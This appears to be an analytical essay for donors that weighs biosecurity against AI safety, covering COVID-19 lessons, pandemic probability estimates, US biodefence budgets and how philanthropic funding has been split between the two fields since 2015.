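Much of the case for stockpiles and early warning draws on the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed perhaps 15 to 35 million people. COVID-19 changed many views about pandemics in general, but people who rank existential risks seem to have barely changed their rankings.

Ord finished *The Precipice*, which estimates both risks, before the outbreak. In March 2020 he did not consider COVID-19 a plausible existential threat, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk on how the risks had changed, he said that none of his estimates had moved far. He called the news on both pandemics and AI mixed, with no clear direction.

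80,000 Hours published a profile of biosecurity in 2016, and Gregory Lewis wrote its replacement, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, as COVID-19 spread in 2020. The new profile treats the death of 10% of humanity as a rough sign that an event threatens civilisation. By that standard, Lewis thought COVID-19 was very unlikely to threaten extinction, though it showed how fast a disease can now travel. He ranked the worst biological risks among the most pressing problems, and 80,000 Hours still places them only somewhat below AI.

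Open Philanthropy had funded biosecurity since 2015. In *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, an undated page from after the outbreak, it wrote that the pandemic had "strengthened our resolve" to prevent anything worse. This statement expresses a firmer commitment to an existing view and doesn't compare biology with AI.

### How likely another pandemic is

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, puts the chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years at about 50%. Its *The Next Pandemic Could Come Soon and Be Deadlier* (2021) reports an estimate by the modelling company Metabiota of 2.5–3.3% a year, or 47–57% over 25 years. A later version, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), is slightly lower, at 2–3% a year, or 40–53% over 25 years.

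History contains too few severe pandemics to give a reliable frequency, so Madhav and colleagues simulated them. For each outbreak they drew the model's inputs from probability distributions, then modelled how the disease would spread around the world, allowing for travel, medical technology and control measures. This gave them 100,000 possible versions of the next year. The share of those years in which a pandemic of a given size begins is its yearly probability, p. Over y years the probability is

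1 − (1 − p)^y,

so 2% a year becomes 40% over 25 years, and 3% becomes 53%.

The comparison with COVID-19 is inexact because Madhav and colleagues use the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022, while their model also counts unreported deaths. In their results, a pandemic that kills 6.5 million people has a nearly 5% chance of occurring each year. The 2–3% figure fits a toll of about 20 to 35 million, which is closer to estimates of COVID-19's actual death toll.

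Other estimates are similar. Researchers at Duke University put the chance of a comparable pandemic at about 2% a year, according to The Independent. The forecasting company Airfinity put it at 27.5% by 2033, or about 3% a year, according to Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic*. The three estimates probably rely on much of the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

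These figures matter more for ordinary pandemic preparedness than for existential risk. Madhav and colleagues left out terrorism and laboratory accidents, which is one reason they call their estimate a lower bound. Even the once-in-a-thousand-years pandemic in their model kills about 220 million people, or 2.8% of humanity, which is less than a third of Lewis's threshold. They warn that the model is least reliable for the worst pandemics, because governments might respond much more forcefully than it assumes, or society might collapse.

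The origin of COVID-19 could tell us more about human-made risks. Ord says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods, which Lewis summarises, assumes a 0.01–0.2% yearly chance that an accident in the United States starts a global pandemic, and multiplies this by four to cover the whole world. This implies a chance of about 1–15% of at least one such pandemic in 20 years, so proof of a leak would favour an estimate at or above the top of the range. But the method also assumes that only 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would cause extinction, so even the top of the range implies an extinction risk from accidents of about 0.008% a century.

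### How well governments responded

In *The Precipice*, Ord expected a clear and present danger to unite people. He now thinks such unity lasts only a few months before people divide along existing national and political lines. He had also held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control in very high regard, and thinks neither lived up to his expectations. One explanation he has heard is that their skills declined over decades in which they were rarely needed.

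*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a post from mid-2020, points out that Western countries had at least a month of warning while the disease spread in China. Most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing, and some people were still comparing the disease to flu in March. A later self-review of the post judged that governments had generally acted faster against the omicron variant. But some of their measures were still poor, such as the travel bans Canada and Britain imposed when omicron was already spreading there.

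Snyder-Beattie thinks the world might have handled a deadlier disease better. He told 80,000 Hours that COVID-19 was in a "dangerous sweet spot", deadly enough to kill many people but perhaps not deadly enough to make society do whatever it took to stop it. His example is SARS, a related disease that places such as South Korea contained. Wiblin said SARS was about ten times as deadly as COVID-19 and that people were more willing to wear masks against it.

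The argument is plausible, but SARS is weak evidence for it because SARS and COVID-19 differed in more than their death rates. People without symptoms could spread COVID-19, and *Possible takeaways* gives this as one reason why the lessons of earlier epidemics didn't apply. SARS may have been easier to contain regardless of how hard people tried. People would also become afraid too late if an engineered disease spread without symptoms.

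### Vaccines, masks and air

The largest good surprise was how quickly vaccines were developed. When Ord wrote his book, a vaccine typically took decades to develop, and the fastest ever had taken ten years. Experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. This is good evidence that medical countermeasures, the fourth of Snyder-Beattie's pillars, can be developed faster than people thought.

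According to Snyder-Beattie, the main problem with N95 masks in the US national stockpile was that there were too few to cover essential workers. This corrected his earlier statement to 80,000 Hours that the stockpile had plenty, but that they had expired and their elastic had broken. The correction matters to a donor because longer-lasting masks would not have solved the problem unless the stockpile had also held many more of them.

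The pandemic also changed scientists' views on how much disease spreads through the air, which Ord says epidemiologists had underestimated. He was struck by how little COVID-19 spread on planes, which he attributes largely to their ventilation and filters. He thinks cleaner air could improve public health as clean water did in the nineteenth century. The stronger case for filtering air is probably the most useful technical lesson for engineered pandemics.

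Ord is also excited about metagenomic sequencing. He thinks that if China had been using it in 2019, doctors would have learned that they were facing a new relative of SARS, and officials would probably have acted soon after. But scientists in Wuhan sequenced the virus quickly without it being in routine use, so the technology might have saved less time than he suggests.

### Whether the disaster led to lasting preparation

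In March 2020 Ord said people mostly learn by trial and error, and that this works only while they "can still feel the sting of the last error". Many biosecurity specialists expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, and planned to protect some of the money before interest faded. By 2024 Ord thought even the burst had not come. He considered spending disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

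*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that society has done surprisingly little to protect itself from the next pandemic. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) still describes a risk that a human-made pathogen will emerge and "we won't be ready for it", though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

Governments were also slow to restrict gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens deadlier or more contagious. By October 2022 none had come close to a global ban. According to Wain-Hobson's *Caring, the problem within*, President Trump later issued an executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson says this progress took 13 years and came from "a most unexpected quarter", and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed.

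Societies handled COVID-19 badly even though experts had predicted such a danger for years. They also survived and adapted, producing vaccines in a year and reacting faster to omicron. But their survival and adaptation provide little evidence about existential risk, because the pandemic killed less than half a percent of humanity and so did not test whether civilisation could withstand a loss of 10%.

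If governments haven't prepared, as the first reading holds, the risk is higher and cheap work remains undone, which favours giving the next dollar to biosecurity. But projects that depend on governments to buy equipment or act on a warning are then less likely to succeed. COVID-19 therefore strengthens the case for things donors can do themselves, such as buying respirators or testing air filters, more than the case for campaigns to change government policy.

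### What AI researchers concluded about warnings

Some people hope that a smaller AI disaster would alarm governments into preventing a larger one. People who study AI risk call such an event a warning shot, and many of them took COVID-19 as a test of the idea.

*Possible takeaways* applies lessons from COVID-19 to a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful gradually. A gradual change should let institutions learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. The post argues that all three were possible with COVID-19 but most institutions failed to do them, so a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one.

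In early 2021, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, advised people to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risk, as practice for AI. Soares (2022) concluded in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that they had achieved "approximately nothing". He thought AI policy would be much harder to improve, because only a few researchers want to do gain-of-function work, while enormous commercial interests favour building AI quickly.

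Commenters objected that COVID-19 is only one example of how governments respond to threats. Governments took strong action after the September 2001 attacks, and they addressed the Y2K computer bug and tracked asteroids without waiting for a disaster. One commenter, based in Britain, had found pandemic policy easy to influence. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of those, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

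I think the objection is stronger against Soares's title than against his advice. One bad response can't show that warnings never work, but it is a good reason not to rely on a warning. Governments also have an advantage with AI that they lack with a virus that spreads on its own, because a company can decide not to release an AI system.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists the conditions for a useful warning. It should come early enough and be sudden, unexpected and shocking. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. The post comes from people who want an immediate halt to more capable general AI, so they have a reason to argue against waiting for such a warning.

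A pandemic made with AI would be shocking and sudden, but according to the post, it would probably fail as a warning. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and in this case they would also have to show that AI had made a real difference. The AI developer's records might help, but the developer may have kept only the conversations its safeguards flagged, which might not include those of an attacker who evaded them. AI would probably also help fight the outbreak, giving people a reason to want more AI.

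The post also predicts that governments will respond by preparing for the next pandemic instead of restricting AI. Someone who works on AI would consider this a wasted warning, but it would be a success for biosecurity and a better response than COVID-19 produced.

### The turn to AI after 2022

Public attention moved to AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ord describes the change over the following year as amazing. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, expressed deep concern, and many leading figures in the field signed a statement on the risk of extinction. By the end of the year, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at a British summit, and Britain and the United States had founded AI safety institutes.

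*Why we're scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks*, from Vox's Future Perfect newsletter in spring 2023, describes the difference between responses to AI and biological risks as mystifying. It argues that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research should be much easier than slowing AI because only a few laboratories do it, yet the response had largely been indifference. The piece attributes the difference mostly to chance.

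Chance is probably only part of the explanation. Anyone could try ChatGPT and see how much AI had improved, and famous scientists were warning about their own field. Meanwhile, as the piece suggests, the restrictions of 2020 had become so unpopular that people often responded to warnings about another pandemic with hostility. Governments also started to take AI risk seriously without any AI disaster, which counts to some extent against Soares's argument, although signing declarations is much easier than restricting a profitable industry.

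There is little evidence of a similar change among people who work on existential risk. Statements from Ord and two organisations cannot represent the field, and there seems to be no survey of the same people both before 2020 and after 2022. The available evidence suggests that AI was already ahead. Respondents to the 2008 conference survey ranked AI above engineered pandemics, as did Ord before COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie recalls that when he worked at an existential-risk institute in Oxford years ago, basically everyone was focused on AI and very few people on biosecurity. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also ranked AI higher, after more than two years of COVID-19 and before ChatGPT was released.

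## Government pandemic budgets and the worst cases

The world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks, according to an April 2024 estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. US biodefence spending has grown from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. People who call biosecurity neglected despite these budgets usually argue that almost none of the money goes to the worst cases. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists, estimates that less than 2% of government health-security money is relevant to catastrophic or extinction-level events.

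### What American budgets pay for

The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) counted $12.1 billion of US biodefence spending across 16 departments and agencies in 2022, excluding classified programmes and emergency COVID-19 funding. The total is less than half of the $27 billion figure for 2026, probably in part because the two figures are based on different definitions of biodefence.

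Very little of this money goes to stopping attacks and accidents before they happen. The White House requested $11.3 billion for 2023, of which the Office of Management and Budget classified $264 million as prevention. That is a little over 2%, although the report's summary gives 6%. Officials had not classified about a quarter of the money, so the true share could be higher. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*, only 2% of more than $36 billion in earlier biodefense funding went to keeping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

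ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) is more recent and detailed. ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the US agency that develops and stockpiles vaccines, drugs and equipment for emergencies. Its budget document covers four health agencies' civilian work on such countermeasures, which received $6.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The individual budget lines, grouped by purpose, add up as follows.

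| Purpose | 2025 funding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural diseases, mainly drug-resistant infections and pandemic flu | $2.1 billion | 31% |
| Listed threats: anthrax, botulism, smallpox, Ebola and Marburg | $0.9 billion | 14% |
| "Threat-agnostic" or "multi-threat" work | $1.1 billion | 17% |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats | $0.6 billion | 8% |
| Staff, stockpile operations, drug regulation, general research and other costs | $2.0 billion | 30% |

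The figures are approximate. ASPR says the numbers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are too high, and the document leaves out military programmes.

The threat-agnostic money is the closest thing here to defence against unknown pathogens. Its 17% share looks much larger than Founders Pledge's 2%, but it includes work only loosely related to that defence. About half of the money is NIH research, including basic science and animal models. Most of the rest goes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where it funds useful work such as wastewater surveillance but also tests that detect exposure to chemicals and radiation. The institute that tests and approves respirators got $23 million. ASPR's programme for "Disease X", a pathogen nobody has identified yet, gets $10 million of the agency's $3.69 billion budget for 2026, according to its operating plan (ASPR, 2026).

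80,000 Hours reports a Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost around $50 billion over 20 years. Governments could afford this $2.5 billion a year, which is about 2% of what the world spends on outbreaks, but they have chosen to spend their money on other things.

### Why so little reaches unknown pathogens

One reason is that governments buy medicines for particular diseases. The Department of Homeland Security lists the biological agents it considers material threats, and agencies then develop products against them. A product normally needs approval from the drug regulator before the national stockpile can buy it, and it is much easier to show that a vaccine works against smallpox than against a disease that does not exist yet.

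These purchases also create long commitments, because medicines expire and many of them have no commercial market. ASPR lists 13 products that have moved or may move from its development programme to the stockpile by 2029, all for anthrax, botulism, smallpox, Ebola, or injuries from radiation and burns. In 2025 the stockpile had $980 million, of which about $500 million went on operations and upkeep and $344 million on products for listed biological agents. Nearly a third of all the money for listed agents was for anthrax and botulism, which do not spread from person to person and so could not cause a pandemic.

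Budgets also follow recent outbreaks. Pandemic flu has the largest budget of any single threat in the agencies' plans for 2025–2029, at $15.7 billion, after a bird flu outbreak that infected 71 people in the United States. The agencies plan to begin work on one species of Ebola as the current outbreak requires. This is reasonable for an agency that wants to save lives in the next ten years, since flu has caused several pandemics and no engineered pathogen has caused one of comparable size. But interest fades between outbreaks. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a former White House official, told Founders Pledge that policymakers "are just sick and tired of hearing about the pandemic".

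Responsibility is also split among agencies. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that the agencies have competing interests and no cohesive plan, which keeps the government from setting clear priorities. CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, as reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), proposes a White House Office of Biopreparedness with authority over the combined budget. Such an office might help, but only if someone told it to plan for the worst cases. Current budget lines are organised by disease, product and agency. No official seems to be accountable for preparing for a pandemic that could end civilisation, though Congress can ask about specific items such as the number of anthrax vaccine doses the country has.

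### Cuts, requests and new money since 2025

The Trump administration began cutting or eliminating many biodefence programmes in early 2025, according to Leader's Edge (2025). Its 2026 budget proposal would have ended ASPR's separate funding, moved its work to the CDC, and cut the CDC's budget from $9.2 billion to $4.3 billion. Congress kept ASPR and raised its funding from $3.63 billion to $3.69 billion. Funding for the NIH institute that studies infectious diseases stayed at $6.5 billion, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page*.

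Stable funding did not protect every programme. According to an opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026), 38 of 82 CDC databases once updated monthly have been discontinued. Most of the 38 covered vaccines, and four covered respiratory diseases.

The administration has again asked for cuts for 2027. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* is for $3.3 billion, $355 million less than in 2026. The request for the infectious-disease institute is $4.75 billion, a cut of more than a quarter. CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* shows the agency's main budget falling from $6.7 billion to $5.5 billion.

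In July 2026, however, the agencies themselves estimated that they need $53.5 billion over the next three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. One of the steepest increases is for threat-agnostic vaccines, drugs and tests at ASPR's development arm, from $43 million in the 2026 request to $4.9 billion in 2027. Officials evidently know about the gap. But ASPR says that the estimate ignores competing priorities and does not replace the president's request, so it is poor evidence that the agencies will get the money.

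The 2026 request also proposed a new $1.7 billion NIH line called "pandemic preparedness" and cuts of more than a third to most of the institute's work on particular diseases. The new line would have raised the threat-agnostic share of the countermeasures budget from 17% to 38%. Any protection it gave against an engineered pandemic would have depended on how NIH spent the money.

Some of the new money is clearly relevant to the worst cases. The 2026 US budget funds a Biothreat Radar Detection System, which SecureBio thinks could give reliable nationwide early warning if officials set it up well. According to 80,000 Hours, Britain is piloting mSCAPE, a system that analyses data from diagnostic laboratories to spot new pathogens.

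### Whether fewer than 100 people work on the worst cases

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "basically fewer than 100 people" work full time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. He did not say how he counted them. His job is to find and fund such people, so he is well placed to know, but he was also recruiting, which gave him a reason to emphasise the shortage.

The project teams he described, which ranged from about ten people to none, are consistent with a small total number of people, and so is the funding. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants since 2015 average roughly $24 million a year, which would pay for about 95 people at an assumed $250,000 each. This is only a rough check, because grants also cover non-staff expenses, recent years may be well above the average, and there are other funders.

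The figure also depends on a narrow definition. The US drug regulator has hundreds of experts on medical countermeasures, and government scientists are developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Few of them would count as working full time on strategies for the worst cases, though some of their work could matter a great deal if one occurred. The number has probably grown since 2025, as new organisations have started to hire. "Fewer than 100" is believable for the specialists Snyder-Beattie had in mind, but too low for everyone whose work would help. The difference matters because, in the formula for the next recruit, a newcomer to a field of 200 people is worth a quarter as much as a newcomer to a field of 50.

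### How much mainstream spending to count

The best argument against calling the field neglected is that ordinary preparedness also reduces the worst risks. An 80,000 Hours profile points out that broad-spectrum vaccines and treatments would make a bioterrorist attack harder to carry out, and that attackers who expect them to work have less reason to try. Gregory Lewis, who contributed to the profile, once estimated that the world spends the equivalent of about $1 billion a year, adjusted for how useful the work is, on reducing catastrophic biological risk. Most of that comes from projects that do not explicitly target such risks.

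So the spending figure S should include some mainstream money, at a discount. If a dollar of ordinary preparedness reduces the worst risks a tenth as much as a dollar of targeted work, it should count as ten cents. The table assumes $100 million a year of targeted work (an invented figure) and $130 billion of mainstream spending. As in earlier examples, biological risk is 2% and AI risk is 25%. Doubling S removes 10% of the biological risk.

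| Share of mainstream spending counted | S for biosecurity | Risk removed by an extra $1 billion | AI safety spending at which the next dollar does equal good in both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 billion | 0.69 percentage points | $1.25 billion a year |
| 1% | $1.4 billion | 0.16 | $17.5 billion |
| 10% | $13.1 billion | 0.021 | $164 billion |
| 50% | $65.1 billion | 0.0044 | $814 billion |

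The last column assumes that the two fields are equally tractable. If the world spends less than the amount shown on AI safety, the next dollar does more good on AI safety than on biosecurity. Counting 1% of mainstream spending toward biosecurity makes the field look 14 times less neglected. If 10% were counted, biosecurity would be the better choice only if the world spent more on AI safety than it now spends on all disease outbreaks.

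The evidence supports a share close to 1%. Lewis's $1 billion is about 0.8% of $130 billion, and Founders Pledge's estimate is below 2%. Both figures come from people who want more work on the worst cases, and Snyder-Beattie reviewed the Founders Pledge report, so they could be too low. A more generous calculation starts from the $6.7 billion American countermeasures budget. It values a threat-agnostic dollar at a quarter of a targeted one, a dollar for chemical, radiological or nuclear threats at nothing, and every other dollar at a twentieth. The total is about $530 million, or 8% of the budget. But this budget is probably more relevant to the worst cases than most outbreak spending, so the share for the whole $130 billion should be lower, and 50% seems far too high.

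Keeping k, the share of risk that a doubling removes, at 10% in every row is also a problem. Doubling a $13 billion effort would buy far more than doubling a $100 million one, so it should remove more of the risk. If S includes a lot of mainstream spending, k should be higher too, which makes the rows less different than they look.

A donor can avoid part of this problem by looking at particular projects. Mainstream funding makes a respirator stockpile less valuable if it has already paid for respirators or something that does the same job, and for the most part it hasn't. If $1 billion spent on the four pillars plan removed only a tenth of biological risk, the reduction would be 0.2 percentage points, slightly more than the prediction in the 1% row. If the plan halved the risk, the reduction would exceed the prediction in every row of the table. The size of government budgets is therefore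 a weak objection to this plan, but a much better objection to donating to vaccine research that governments already fund.

### The same question for AI safety

AI safety also receives mainstream spending. Companies pay people to make their models reliable, secure and hard to misuse, partly because customers want this. Governments test models for many dangers, most of which fall far short of existential catastrophe. Only some of this work reduces the risk of AI takeover, while the rest has almost no effect on it. Work that mainly lets a company release a model sooner might even deserve a negative weight.

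Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world spends $500 million a year on work aimed at AI catastrophes, and that companies and governments spend another $5 billion on other kinds of AI safety. S for AI is then $500 million if none of the $5 billion counts and $3 billion if half of it does. If S for biosecurity includes only targeted work, the break-even point is $1.25 billion, so the result depends on how much of the $5 billion counts. If S for biosecurity also includes 1% of mainstream pandemic spending, the break-even point rises to $17.5 billion. S for AI is far below that even if the full $5 billion counts, so AI safety comes out ahead unless biosecurity is considerably more tractable.

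Using different rules for the two fields can easily make a comparison of their spending misleading. Ignoring government pandemic budgets while counting everything an AI company calls safety makes biosecurity look more neglected than it is, and doing the reverse makes AI safety look more neglected than it is. The weights don't have to be equal, since a dollar spent on preventing jailbreaks may reduce the risk of AI takeover more or less than a dollar of flu research reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic. But in both fields, the weight should measure how much of the worst risk a dollar removes compared with a dollar of targeted work in that field. An AI company's safeguards against biological misuse should count in both fields.

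## How philanthropic money has been divided since 2015

Philanthropists spend far less on outbreaks than governments do, but they pay for much of the work aimed at the worst possible outbreaks. Coefficient Giving is the biggest donor to AI safety and a major donor to biosecurity. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It started making grants to reduce catastrophic risks in 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

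There seems to be no yearly series that covers both fields with the same definitions throughout, so the table combines several counts.

| Period | Donor | AI | Biosecurity | AI-to-biosecurity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | Open Philanthropy | Ahead in most years | Usually second | Above 1 in most years |
| 2019 | All effective altruist donors | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 |
| February–June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $20 million | $30 million | 0.7 |
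| First half of 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $15–25 million | $14 million | 1.0–1.7 |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $46 million | No matching figure | – |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion (full-year forecast) | Over $150 million (so far) | 6.7 |

The first row describes a chart in NunoSempere's *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022). The 2019 row includes some guesses about undocumented donations. Both 2022 counts come from comments on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), and the 2023 figure is from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The last three rows are the funder's own figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

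The 2026 ratio is probably too high, because it compares a forecast for the whole year with a total for part of it. If biosecurity grants reached $150 million by the end of August and continued at the same rate, they would total $225 million for the year, and the ratio would be about 4.4. If they reached $150 million at the end of September instead, the ratio would be 5. Grants to both fields slightly more than doubled in 2025, so the ratio seems to have stayed near 5 while the amounts grew quickly.

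Even a full-year total would be a poor measure of what the fields spend in 2026, because Coefficient Giving reports commitments and some of its grants cover more than one year. It has committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

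The AI figures may also be too low, because they cover technical safety, security and field-building but may leave out grants from Coefficient Giving's separate AI policy team. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) counts about $400 million for 2025, using the grants listed on two of the funder's public pages. That total would raise the 2025 ratio from 5.4 to 6.2.

### Where the categories changed

The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding rose from about 1 to more than 5 partly because people changed what they counted. Sources give three figures for this funder's AI grants in 2024 alone. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, gives roughly $50 million for technical safety research. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* finds $63.6 million in the public grants database. Coefficient Giving's figure of $168 million also includes security and field-building. Dividing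 these figures by the same $30 million for biosecurity gives ratios of 1.7, 2.1 and 5.6.

Field-building grants are the hardest to assign to one cause. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, describes a team that funds courses, career advice and mentoring for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks generally. Some of those people go into biosecurity, so if the $168 million includes all of this team's grants, some of the money counted as AI funding helps both fields.

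Labels caused a different problem in 2022. The database could give a grant two labels, but the downloadable version kept only one. Counting only the grants labelled as AI in that version gives $1.8 million for the first half of the year, because it listed a grant of over $13 million only under "Longtermism". Adding that grant gives about $15 million. Adding everything else under "Longtermism" except a $3 million grant for educational videos gives about $25 million, which is why the table shows a range.

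Some biosecurity funding has also been recorded under other categories. Open Philanthropy kept a separate category for scientific research, and its *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* lists 16 grants worth over $36 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes a grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. That grant was only $37,000, for improving AI benchmarks, but larger projects on AI-assisted biology raise the same question of how to classify them.

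Some of the increase in the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding is still real. Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety in roughly its first seven years of grants in that area. Its main biosecurity programme had an early running total of just over $200 million, according to an Open Philanthropy page. The periods don't match exactly, but the resulting ratio of about 1.7 is much lower than any in the funder's recent figures.

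Running totals are less useful for recent years. Coefficient Giving's listed total of $260 million for biosecurity must omit many recent grants, because its figures for 2024 to 2026 alone add up to at least $245 million. A $300 million respirator stockpile would cost less than two years of its biosecurity funding at the 2026 rate.

The public database has similar gaps. Berger says it generally excludes money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. *Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025), an update of the 2022 count, first concluded that effective altruist grants were falling, but Rubens withdrew the claim after adding missing data. A commenter on it estimated that the database might lack as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced a site that combines several funders' records.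 The site showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025 until a reader noticed newer ones on the funder's own pages.

### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund was among the largest donors to both biosecurity and AI, and it gave more to biosecurity. The fund opened in February with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion. By June it had given $30 million to biosecurity and $20 million to AI. The AI money funded 76 grants, ranging from $50,000 for one person's safety research to $5 million for a language-model research assistant. By August the AI total had reached about $32 million.

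FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August, and some organisations also lost money they were expecting.

Losing the Future Fund probably hurt biosecurity more than AI safety. In the first half of 2022, the fund supplied about two thirds of the money that it and Open Philanthropy together gave to biosecurity, and between 44% and 57% of what they gave to AI. Counting smaller donors would change these shares, but AI safety had more of them to fall back on, including the fund of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

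NunoSempere doubted that Open Philanthropy had enough staff to evaluate another $100 million of grants a year, even if it wanted to replace FTX. Four years later the funder was committing more than ten times that amount, but the doubt was reasonable at the time, because it needed those years to hire people and change how it approves grants.

FTX also affected causes it didn't fund, by changing how much other donors could give to them. According to *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* (2023), FTX's money allowed Open Philanthropy to give more to smaller funds. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million a year to the global health charities GiveWell recommends, but dropped that plan partly because FTX collapsed.

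### Other large donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, gives much more to AI than to biosecurity. In 2025 it allocated $34.33 million, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1 (JuanGarcia, 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). Tallinn has strong views about which AI work he wants, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, so the split reflects one donor's priorities. It also changes little when other donors change their giving, because the fund gives out a roughly fixed sum. The fund plans to give $20–40 million in 2026.

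Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and forecasts about $350 million for 2026. The forecast doubles the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of the year, so a few large gifts in the spring could have made it much too high.

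The bulletin's figures add up to roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The figure of $200–225 million for biosecurity covers only Coefficient Giving and leaves out donors such as Sentinel Bio, so dividing the 2026 AI safety total by it gives a ratio of 8 or 9, which is too high.

The newest large donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 it pledged to give at least $1 billion over the following year. Its grants in 2024 came to $7.6 million, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). In October 2025 it had promised $25 billion, without a deadline, for curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. The foundation can afford this, since OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion.

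Most of the $1 billion is for work outside both fields. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* divides it among medicine, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity. The foundation has set aside $50 million for community organisations in 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Its first medical grants totalled $100 million.

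Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads the resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He does not say how much each area will get, and there seems to be no published figure for biosecurity as of late 2026. An equal split would give biosecurity about $32 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving spent on it in all of 2024, but nothing suggests that the foundation will divide the money equally.

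The bulletin forecasts that $250 million of the foundation's 2026 money will go to AI safety. That is a guess based partly on the same $130 million, so the figure may include grants for pandemics and cybersecurity.

### How a shared bar divides the money

If a funder has a fixed budget for each cause, AI safety and biosecurity compete for money only when it sets those budgets. If it has one budget for everything, it can rank all the proposals by how much good each dollar would do and fund them in order until the money runs out. To be funded, a proposal must then do at least as much good per dollar as the last project the budget covers.

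Suppose a funder has $100 million and every project costs $20 million. It scores four AI projects at 10, 8, 5 and 3 and four biosecurity projects at 9, 6, 4 and 2. It can afford the top five, three in AI and two in biosecurity, so the bar for funding is a score of 5. If a new AI project scores 7, it replaces the weakest funded AI project, and biosecurity loses nothing. If a second new AI project also scores 7, it replaces the biosecurity project that scored 6. Under a shared bar, the two fields compete only for the last places, which a global health project with a high enough score could also take.

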